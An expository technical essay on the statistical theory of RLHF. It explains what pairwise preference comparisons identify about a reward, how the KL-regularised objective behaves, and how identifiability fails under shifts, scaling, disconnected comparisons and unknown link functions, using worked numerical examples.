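# Why preference-based alignment works in theory: what pairwise comparisons identify and what the KL-regularised objective guarantees

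## How preference training works and what has to be true for it to succeed

Preference training adjusts a language model using human judgements about which of two answers is better. A developer collects many of these judgements, fits a numerical score (the reward) to them, and then changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for departing from the starting model limits how far it can change. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as a central framework for aligning large language models with human preferences.

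In preference training, the developer infers what a good answer is from annotators' choices instead of writing down a definition. Each step of this inference rests on assumptions that may not hold for a particular group of annotators and a particular model. The theory makes these assumptions precise, so someone planning a training run can check at least some of them.

### The model, the annotators and the data

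A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting to obtain reward, π is called a *policy*, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Training starts from a fixed *reference policy*, π_ref, which is usually a model that developers have already trained on a large body of text and then on example answers written by people.

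The next step is to collect comparisons. To train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Each ranking yielded one comparison for every pair of responses, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. The training set for the reward covered about 33,000 prompts.

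Those 36 comparisons carry less information than 36 separate judgements would, because they come from one person reading one prompt on one occasion. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data, fitting accidents of the sample at the expense of new cases. The team instead kept each prompt's comparisons together in one batch. The standard theory assumes independent comparisons, so the total number of comparisons overstates how much independent data a developer has.

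Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. However, each comparison provides very little information. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer. The record contains the prompt, the two responses and that choice, but not the reason for it or how large the difference in quality was.

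### From comparisons to a reward

To get from choices to a score, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x,y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward difference into a probability; a function in this role is called a *link function*. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Equivalently, the reward difference is the *log-odds* of the preference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

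In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to infer how far apart two items are on a scale from how often people judge one better than the other. He assumed that the perceived quality of an item, such as a handwriting specimen, varies from one occasion to the next according to a normal distribution. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model for tournaments in the 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews the many justifications given since then and adds another, that under plausible constraints the model maximises an explicit measure of simplicity. This is a good reason to try the model first, but it isn't evidence that human judgements follow it.

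Consider one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C.

| Response | True reward | Probability under π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 |

Of the three responses, A is the best and also the rarest. Its reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers A to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731, B to C with the same probability, and A to C with probability σ(2) = 0.881. So B wins more than a quarter of its comparisons with A, although A is better.

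A developer sees only the choices and has to work backwards. The usual method is *maximum likelihood*: pick the reward under which the observed choices would have been most probable. In practice this means minimising

−Σ log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other one, and the sum runs over all records. Suppose annotators compare A and B 1,000 times and choose A 731 times. The likelihood is highest when σ of the reward difference equals 0.731, which puts the difference at log(731/269), or 1.00. For real prompts nobody has a thousand judgements of the same pair. The developer therefore fits a *reward model*, typically a copy of the language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and relies on it to carry what it has learned from some prompts over to others.

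### From a reward to a new policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy to maximise it. The trouble is that the learned reward is only an estimate, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard warning that a policy may exploit its errors if nothing else restrains the training. The restraint is a penalty on the *KL divergence* from the reference policy:

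KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

with the sum over all responses y. This is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of its probability divided by the reference probability. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one concentrates on responses that the old one rarely produced. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The *KL-regularised objective* is then

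expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts, where β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it in this form, and Liu and colleagues give the same formula with τ in place of β.

The three-response example shows how much depends on β. The table uses the true rewards to compare the reference policy, a policy that shifts some probability towards A, and a policy that always answers A.

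| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 (reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.77 |

The policy that always gives the best answer scores worse on the objective than the unchanged reference policy at β = 1, but much better at β = 0.1. The policy that maximises the objective, called the *KL-optimal policy*, has an exact formula that reweights the reference probabilities according to reward.

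Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep responses varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's training data make its scores trustworthy. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty also helped define the task, because annotators judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. It therefore substituted for preferences that nobody collected, so changing its weight, β, changes what the developer is asking for.

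The classic algorithm for reaching the optimum is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and raises the probability of the better ones in small steps. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed that learning a reward from comparisons and optimising it could work at scale, on Atari games and simulated robots. Their annotators compared clips one or two seconds long, and a simulated robot could learn to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and InstructGPT extended it to a broad range of instructions in 2022. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later alternative, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

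### The argument in five links

The case for expecting all this to produce a better model is a chain, and it fails if any link fails.

1. The preferences have a reward behind them. Some function r exists whose differences, passed through σ, equal the annotators' real preference probabilities. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong assumption, since one number per response has to account for every pairwise choice. Christiano and colleagues already departed from it in 2017: they added a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the gap.
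2. The data identify the reward. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind collected would fix it uniquely. Comparisons can fix only differences between rewards for the same prompt, as rewards of 12, 11 and 10 would produce the same choices as 2, 1 and 0. The objective ranks policies identically in both cases, so this particular gap does no harm.
3. A finite sample estimates the reward well enough. With only ten comparisons of A and B, there is about a 10% chance that B draws level with A or beats it.
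4. The objective turns the estimated reward into a good policy. Whatever policy comes out best on the *learned reward*, after the penalty, must also do well on the true one.
5. Training finds that policy. The objective defines an optimum over all possible policies, while the algorithm adjusts the parameters of one network using sampled responses, and it may end up somewhere else.

A later step in preference training cannot make up for a weakness in an earlier one. If the reward is badly wrong, optimising it perfectly makes matters worse.

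Theoretical guarantees for preference learning often depend on whether the truth is *realisable*, meaning that it lies inside the family of models that the developer is fitting. If no member of the family matches the truth, the model is *misspecified*. For example, a reward model that registered only length would have to predict 0.5 for two equally long responses, A and B, even if the true probability were 0.731, and more data would not help. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that in the realisable case the maximum-likelihood objective recovers the true preference probabilities for the pairs that the data cover. Under misspecification it recovers the closest available fit, which depends on the comparisons the developer collected because pairs that appear more often count for more.

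*Coverage* is how much probability the data or the reference policy gives to the responses that a good policy would produce. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison from π_ref. Then A is paired with B in 6% of draws and with C in 12%, while B is paired with C in 36%. The remaining 46% pair a response with itself and provide no information. Most of the useful comparisons are therefore between B and C, the two worse responses. If π_ref gave A a probability of 0.001, only about one draw in 500 would include it, and the data would contain almost no information about the best response.

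### What counts as success

Saying that preference training "works" can mean that the reward model predicts preferences, that the trained policy earns more true reward, or that the resulting model is safe to use. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Prediction is the easiest to measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training, by its calibration (whether responses it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time) and by the behaviour it leads to. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the annotators who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. Even the true reward would score below 100%, because annotators' choices are noisy. In the three-response example, it would predict only 78.1% of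 choices if the three pairs were equally common, and two annotators who both followed the model would agree just 66.8% of the time. Calibration matters separately because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 have the same accuracy as the true ones but double every difference, which weakens the penalty as much as halving β would.

True reward is harder to measure because nobody can observe it when the annotators are human. Researchers therefore use an artificial annotator whose reward they know. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of positive and negative reviews, and found that training on 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons optimised its score nearly as well as training on the score directly. The result is good evidence about estimation and training, but it doesn't show whether people's preferences have a reward behind them, because the experiment supplied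 one. The artificial annotator also always chose the higher-scoring text, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the noise that human annotators add.

Most of the theorems concern prediction and true reward. They address safety only as far as the annotators' judgements reflect it, and those judgements can miss a good deal. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 work, annotators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, although the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some annotators were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The InstructGPT team measured harms separately from preferences, with mixed results. On tasks where the answer should come only from the text supplied, the trained models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model they started from. They produced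 about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Annotators had put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluation the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which it described as what it really cared about.

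## What comparisons reveal about a reward when the standard model holds

Suppose that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the developer can collect unlimited comparisons. There is then no misspecification or sampling error, but infinitely many rewards would still produce the same data. Whether that matters depends on how those rewards differ and on what the developer wants to do with them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) accordingly calls a preference model identifiable if infinite, exhaustive data suffice to infer a reward that is behaviourally equivalent to the true one, even if the numbers differ.

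### The zero point of each prompt

As the rewards of 12, 11 and 10 showed, adding the same number to all the rewards for a prompt changes no choice probability. The number, written b(x), may differ between prompts, and it cancels:

[r(x,y) + b(x)] − [r(x,y′) + b(x)] = r(x,y) − r(x,y′).

If annotators compare all the responses to a prompt and their noise level is fixed, the comparisons determine the rewards for that prompt up to an additive constant. This follows from a theorem that Duncan Luce published in 1959 and *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) restates. If every option has some chance of being chosen, and the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available, then the utility behind the choices is unique up to such a constant.

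Statisticians fix the constant by convention, for example by setting one item's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. The choice changes the standard errors of the individual scores but not the fitted differences between them. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, prove that the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance. Setting a single item's score to zero can increase the standard errors of all the others if that item's score is poorly estimated.

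The constant matters when a requirement sets an absolute threshold on reward. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study training in which the policy must give a protected group at least a minimum expected reward. In the three-response example, the reference policy has an expected reward of 0.50 and fails a minimum of 1. Adding 10 to every reward makes it pass without changing any preference probability. Requiring a minimum improvement over the reference policy avoids this problem, since the policy with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gains 0.70 in both cases. However, a policy that improves greatly on a poor reference policy can still be poor.

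For the same reason, a score of 5 for a poem and 3 for an answer about tax law don't show that the poem is the better response. A developer who keeps every response that scores above a fixed value is relying on a constant for each prompt that the comparisons don't determine. One remedy is to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this, and enough such comparisons would replace the separate constants with a single one. The paper also finds that, under assumptions about how scores are distributed, responses to different prompts differ more in score on average than responses to the same prompt, which makes them easier to label correctly. But annotators would need a stable view of how a good poem ranks against a mediocre tax answer, and it isn't obvious that they have one.

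### Responses that no chain of comparisons connects

For each prompt, the responses form a graph in which a line joins any two that annotators have compared. Reward differences add up along the lines, so if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C, even if nobody has compared A with C. If the graph is in separate pieces, adding any number to all the rewards in one piece doesn't change the probability of any observed choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general rule that comparisons identify reward differences only where the comparison data reach.

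In ordinary preference data, responses to different prompts are always in different pieces. A dataset of 10,000 prompts with one pair each has 10,000 pieces of two responses. Repeating those comparisons forever would determine only 10,000 score differences, one per prompt. All other differences, including those among the new responses that the policy writes during training, depend on how the reward model generalises.

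Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, η·φ(x,y). As Liu and colleagues explain, fitting it is then a logistic regression on feature differences, so the data identify only the directions of η that affect reward differences. A feature with the same value for both responses, such as the language of the prompt, cancels, so the data don't constrain its weight. The data also can't separate the weights of features that always vary together. If one response in every pair is more accurate by one unit and also longer by one unit, a reward equal to accuracy and a reward equal to length fit equally well, but they generalise differently. For a new response that is one unit more accurate but one unit shorter than its rival, the accuracy reward predicts a win 73.1% of the time and the length reward predicts 26.9%.

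Let Δ be the difference between the feature vectors of two compared responses. Latham and Moharrami show that the weights are identifiable exactly when the average of ΔΔᵀ over the comparison distribution has full rank, which means that the differences span the whole feature space. If they don't, some direction v is at right angles to every difference, and adding a multiple of v to the weights changes no comparison probability. Even with full rank, a direction with a very small eigenvalue is identifiable in principle but almost impossible to measure, and this can happen when the reference policy gives every response some probability. The condition also assumes fixed features, whereas developers usually train the features and the weights together.

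### When the best fit is infinite

With finite data, the likelihood can also lack a maximum, even if every response is connected to every other. Suppose annotators compare A and B ten times and choose A every time. If d is A's reward minus B's, the likelihood is σ(d)¹⁰, which keeps rising as d grows.

Lester Ford found the condition for a finite solution in 1957. For every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other group. Wu and colleagues express this as a graph with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, where it must be possible to get from any response to any other by following the arrows. They prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient for the logistic form used in preference training. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, those three results are enough to make all the estimates finite,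 even though no pair has wins in both directions.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that nobody can check Ford's condition until the outcomes are in. A planner can only estimate how likely it is to hold. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a simple bound for a connected graph of n responses with at least L comparisons of each compared pair. The probability is at least

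1 − n(n−1) [κ/(1+κ)]^L,

where κ is e raised to the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. In the three-response example κ is e², or about 7.4. Fifty comparisons per pair give a probability of at least 98.9%, while with ten the bound is below zero and therefore useless.

Preference datasets often fall far short of this. If a prompt has only two responses and one annotator compares them once, the winner has never lost and Ford's condition fails for that prompt. A network flexible enough to fit each prompt separately can then keep reducing its loss throughout training by widening the gaps between scores. The final gaps depend partly on regularisation and on when training stopped, so a developer shouldn't read them as measurements of how much better one response is than another.

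### Reward measured in units of noise

Annotators also differ in how consistently they choose. If T is their noise level, the model becomes

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ([r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] / T).

Multiplying r and T by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons reveal only r/T. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with T = 1 give the same probabilities as rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with T = 2. The usual formula leaves T out, so it measures reward in units of annotator noise.

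*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where assuming the wrong noise level for the players biases the scale of the recovered rewards. In preference training, careless annotators shrink the learned reward. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 but T is 2, the developer recovers 1, 0.5 and 0. This has the same effect on the trained policy as doubling β.

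A constraint can remove the ambiguity. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how much a user cares about each of several known quality scores. They require the weights on these scores to be non-negative and to sum to one, so the weights and the noise can't be rescaled together. The weights and the noise level are then both identifiable if the compared outputs differ in enough directions. The sum-to-one rule only fixes a unit, but that suits their aim of mixing specialised models in the right proportions.

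Some ambiguities remain even when T is known. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who attend only partly to quality and otherwise follow habits, such as preferring a familiar format. Without further restrictions, the data can't separate reward, attention and habit. If habit adds a fixed amount to each response's score, the Bradley–Terry model still fits perfectly. Suppose only B has a familiar layout, which adds 1.5 to its score when annotators are in a hurry. Their choices then follow the model exactly with rewards of 2, 2.5 and 0, and B beats A 62% of the time. Tests of fit can't detect this problem, so a good fit isn't evidence that the reward reflects considered judgement.

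### What survives an unknown link function

The order of the rewards is identifiable even if the link function is not logistic. If the probability of preferring y to y′ is F(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where F is some increasing function with F(t) + F(−t) = 1, the response with the higher reward still wins more than half the time. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) bases its training method on only the sign of each reward difference, because recovering the numerical reward without knowing the link is difficult, if not impossible.

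The shared link also allows indirect comparisons. *Time will tell* (2018), a paper on recovering preferences from noisy choices, shows how to use a third option to order two that nobody has compared. If A beats C more often than B beats C, A has a higher reward than B. We can rank the gaps between rewards in a similar way. In the three-response example, A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, so the two gaps are equal whatever F is, and the rewards are known up to shift and scale.

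That holds only because of the rewards chosen for this example. If A's true reward were 3, it would beat B 88.1% of the time and C 95.3% of the time, while B would still beat C 73.1% of the time. These figures show that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, but not how much larger, because for any ratio above 1 there is an F that fits them.

Even two standard links can be hard to tell apart from data. If A beats B in 73.1% of comparisons and B beats C equally often, the logistic link predicts that A beats C in 88.1% of comparisons, and a link based on the normal distribution predicts 89.1%. Distinguishing these predictions would take roughly 4,000 comparisons of A with C, even if the other probabilities were known exactly.

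Additional measurements can restore the numerical information. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, prove that item scores are identifiable up to shift and positive scale with an unknown F if each comparison comes with a suitable handicap. The handicap is a measured quantity that varies continuously and shifts the odds towards one side. It must range widely enough to offset any difference in merit and noise, and the noise must be symmetric and independent of the handicap. A's advantage over B then equals the handicap that makes the two equally likely to be preferred.

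Their toy example shows why the range matters. The true gap is 1, the noise lies between −1 and 1, and the handicap always favours one side by more than 2. The handicap therefore decides every comparison, and any gap between 0 and 1 would give the same results. Ordinary preference data have no obvious equivalent of a handicap, but a developer who wants only a policy may not need one, since *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) fits policies under an unknown link without first recovering the reward.

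### Matching the ambiguity to the task

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this kind of analysis into a general method. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward R and returns whatever unlimited data would show. Two rewards with f(R₁) = f(R₂) are indistinguishable, and a learner could end up with either. They treat the downstream task as another function, g, which might return the best policy. The task tolerates the ambiguity in the data exactly when

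f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for every pair of rewards.

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does no harm if the task is to name the best response, but it can change the answer if the task is to decide whether a policy's expected reward reaches 1. Anything a developer computes from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so no later processing can restore what the data left out. But combining two data sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone, provided neither source's ambiguity contains the other's.

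The framework covers tasks in which an agent moves between states over many steps and receives a reward at each one. A *trajectory* is a complete run, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards, where a discount factor γ below 1 reduces later rewards. For a language model, the state is the text so far and each step adds a token.

*Potential shaping* is the step-by-step counterpart of adding a constant. It assigns every state u a number h(u) and adds γh(u′) − h(u) to the reward for moving from u to u′. Along a trajectory these terms cancel, leaving the return lower by the value of h at the starting state. If all starting states have the same h, every return falls by the same amount and no comparison between complete trajectories changes. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, h may differ between prompts, which gives the offset b(x) again.

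In the main results for trajectories below, a *fragment* is any finite part of a trajectory, and "noisy" means that choices follow the logistic formula.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough for optimal behaviour in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact return of each complete trajectory | Shaping with h = 0 at the start; any reward for unreachable steps | Yes |
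| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal h at every start; any reward for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any reward for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of step rewards and their zero; any reward for impossible steps | Not always |
| Comparisons of lotteries over complete trajectories | Shaping with equal h at every start; positive scaling; any reward for unreachable steps | Yes |

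Noisy comparisons carry more information than noiseless ones because logistic noise depends on the size of the gap, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are. Annotators who never err would choose A over B and B over C whether the rewards were 2, 1 and 0 or 2, 1.9 and 0. Ziegler and colleagues used an artificial annotator of this kind.

The lost information matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A coin flip between A and C is then worth 1 on average, exactly as good as B. If B's reward were 1.9 instead, the coin flip would be much worse than B. Asking annotators to compare gambles like this one recovers the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. The advantage of noisy data holds only if the noise has the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues stress, because many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps.

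*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) notes that choice probabilities for all pairs of sequences determine the return up to a constant, but not necessarily the reward at each step. For example, if a language model's two-token response has a return of 2, the token rewards could be 2 and 0 or 1 and 1, ignoring the discount. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, but comparisons of whole responses don't justify using a reward model's token-level scores to find out which word annotators disliked.

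The guarantees in the table apply to one fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment can be almost entirely unconstrained in another where actions have different effects. Their theorem doesn't cover trajectory comparisons, which are less ambiguous in this respect, but comparisons still provide no information about steps that were impossible during training. This matters little for plain text, where adding a token always has the same effect, but more for models that act through software or machines.

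### Separating mean from variance with two anchors

Some reward models predict a spread as well as a score. The Gaussian version uses Thurstone's assumption of normally distributed perceived quality, with mean r(x,y) and standard deviation s(x,y) for each response. The probability of preferring y to y′ is then

Φ( [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] / √[s(x,y)² + s(x,y′)²] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attraction is that the model could distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that divides opinion.

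Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons alone can't determine both the means and the standard deviations of a reward model. Their first proposition shows that every preference probability stays the same if we add a constant to all the means, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. The constant cancels in the numerator, and the multiplier cancels between numerator and denominator. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the noise, so only the constant is free, but a model that learns the variance leaves the scale undetermined too.

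With few responses per prompt, the problem is worse than the proposition implies. Here are two versions of the three-response example under the Gaussian model.

| | A: mean (variance) | B: mean (variance) | C: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2 (0.50) | 1 (0.50) | 0 (0.50) |
| Version 2 | 2.5 (0.16) | 1.5 (0.84) | 0 (1.41) |

In both versions, A beats B 84.1% of the time, B beats C 84.1% of the time and A beats C 97.7% of the time, yet no shift or rescaling turns one version into the other. Different versions can give the same results because three probabilities can't determine three means and three variances.

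The remedy is to ask about single responses. Choose two quality thresholds τ₁ < τ₂, which might stand for "acceptable" and "good", and record how often a response reaches each. Fang and colleagues call these labels *anchors*. Under the Gaussian model the probability of reaching threshold k is qₖ = Φ((r − τₖ)/s). Their second proposition states that q₁ and q₂ together determine both r and s. To see why, let zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ), which gives two equations:

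r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and then r = τ₁ + s z₁. The denominator can't be zero, because a response always has a better chance of reaching the lower threshold than the higher one. A single threshold would give only one equation for two unknowns. With thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, response B passes them 76% and 24% of the time in Version 1, and 86% and 50% of the time in Version 2, so the anchors distinguish the two versions.

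This argument doesn't use the comparisons. With unlimited data, the anchors alone would identify the reward. Comparisons only help to estimate it when data is limited. The thresholds set the reward's zero and unit, so they have to mean the same thing for every prompt. If annotators apply a stricter standard of "good" to poems than to tax advice, the offset b(x) returns.

Fang and colleagues also bound the estimation error. At best, their bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the smaller of the numbers of comparisons and anchors, α measures how smooth the true functions are, and d is the number of features. A large set of comparisons therefore can't make up for a shortage of anchors. The bound also shrinks extremely slowly for language models. With α = 2 and 4,096 features, the size that Liu and colleagues list for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, raising n from one to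 a million reduces n^(−α/(2α+d)) by less than 1%. The theorem shows that anchors work in principle, but it is little help in deciding how many to collect.

The experiments are harder to interpret than the propositions. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry reward, 73.2% for a Gaussian reward without anchors and 82.1% for one with them. On a second test, PPE-P, the same anchored model scored 56.3%, below the Bradley–Terry reward's 59.3%. Better identification may explain only part of the gain on RewardBench, because the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or a language model judge and gave the anchored models information that the others lacked. A simulation with known means and variances gives cleaner evidence. The anchored model recovered both, and models trained only on comparisons did not.

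### Checking a dataset

A developer can check most of this before training. In one version of the earlier example, annotators chose A over B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and have never seen C.

1. Find the pieces. For each prompt, link the responses that annotators have compared. Here A and B form one piece and C another, so rewards of 2, 1 and c fit equally well for every value of c.
2. Follow the wins. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a procedure for sorting every pair. If chains of wins lead both ways between two responses, the fitted difference is finite. If they lead only one way, the fitted probability is 1 and the difference is infinite. If there is no chain at all, the data provide no basis for comparison. A and B have each beaten the other, so their fitted difference is finite (1.00, as before). No chain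 connects C to either of them.
3. Check what the features add. A linear reward model can determine the difference between A and C only if their feature difference is a combination of the differences in compared pairs. Suppose the only feature is the number of correct facts, which is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The model then infers that C lies 2 below A. If C also differs in tone, while A and B share the same tone, the weight on tone is free and so is C's reward. A neural reward model will still output a definite number for C, but that number comes from the model's assumptions.
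4. Compare the remaining freedom with the intended use. Choosing between A and B needs nothing more. An absolute quality threshold needs anchors or some other fixed zero, and a chosen value of β has a definite meaning only relative to the annotators' noise.

The gap is serious in this example because the reference policy produces C 60% of the time. If the reward model happened to score C at 3, optimisation would favour the worst response. Comparing C with B alone is enough to close the gap, provided that annotators continue until each has won at least once.

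## Testing whether a single score can represent the preferences

In practice, a developer has records of annotators' choices but does not know whether the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. There may be no reward whose differences reproduce those choices. The developer could in principle use the data to test whether such a reward exists, but most preference datasets lack the necessary comparisons.

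### From records to preference probabilities

Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a random record has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. Pukdee and colleagues define the *conditional preference distribution* as the probability that y wins, given that the record compares y with y′:

ω(y, y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)].

If A beats B in 4.4% of all records and B beats A in 1.6%, then ω(A, B) is 4.4/(4.4 + 1.6), or 0.73. The definition doesn't assume a reward, and it applies equally to human annotators, language models and automatic rules. ω is undefined for pairs that never appear in the records.

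A reward reproduces these probabilities exactly when some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every compared pair. The left side is the odds that y beats y′. Under the Bradley–Terry model those odds are e raised to the reward difference, so h = e^r works, and in the other direction r = log h turns any such h into a reward. In the three-response example h is 7.39 for A, 2.72 for B and 1 for C. The condition becomes more demanding as responses are added. Ten responses have 45 pairs, each with its own odds, and the model has to match all 45 with nine free numbers.

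### Winners and losers from separate sources

One way of building a dataset guarantees that a reward exists. Suppose one process writes the winning response and another independently writes the losing one, with probabilities p₊(y|x) and p₋(y|x). The odds then factorise as required, and the reward is

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)].

For example, a strong model might write A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a weak model with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The rewards are then 1.79, 0 and −1.79, and A beats C in 97.3% of the records that compare them. The Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, although no annotator has judged any of the responses. The reward measures how much more likely the strong model is to write a response than the weak model is, so if the strong model also writes longer answers, the reward will favour length.

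A reward can fit ω even when winners and losers in the developer's dataset are dependent. Pukdee and colleagues prove only that, whenever a reward fits ω, some dataset with the same ω has independent winners and losers. For example, if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model but compare only A with B and B with C, then whenever A wins, the loser must be B. Winners and losers are therefore strongly dependent, even though the model holds exactly.

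Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating a dataset as suspect if someone made each winning response by editing the losing one, because the two are then dependent. The A–B–C case shows that dependence alone does not mean the model fails. But if the edited version wins automatically, ω is 1 for every such pair, and no finite reward difference gives a probability of 1. If annotators judge the edited pairs afresh, the model may still hold.

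### What training recovers when no reward fits

When no reward fits, maximum likelihood finds the closest one available. To see what "closest" means, group the records by pair. Let w be the share of records that compare y with y′, and let q = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) be the model's prediction. The pair contributes

−w [ω log q + (1 − ω) log(1 − q)]

to the expected loss. The bracket with its minus sign is the cross-entropy between two coin flips, and it equals the entropy of the first plus the KL divergence between them. The entropy depends only on the annotators. Summing over pairs gives

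expected loss = constant + Σ w · KL(ω ‖ q).

Training finds the preferences closest to the true ones among those that a reward function can produce, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this with a small neural network and 16 artificial responses. They altered a Bradley–Terry distribution so that no reward fitted it exactly but the closest reward stayed the same. As the number of records rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward approached this closest reward on both the original and the altered data. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data. Convergence of the learned reward therefore does not show that the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences.

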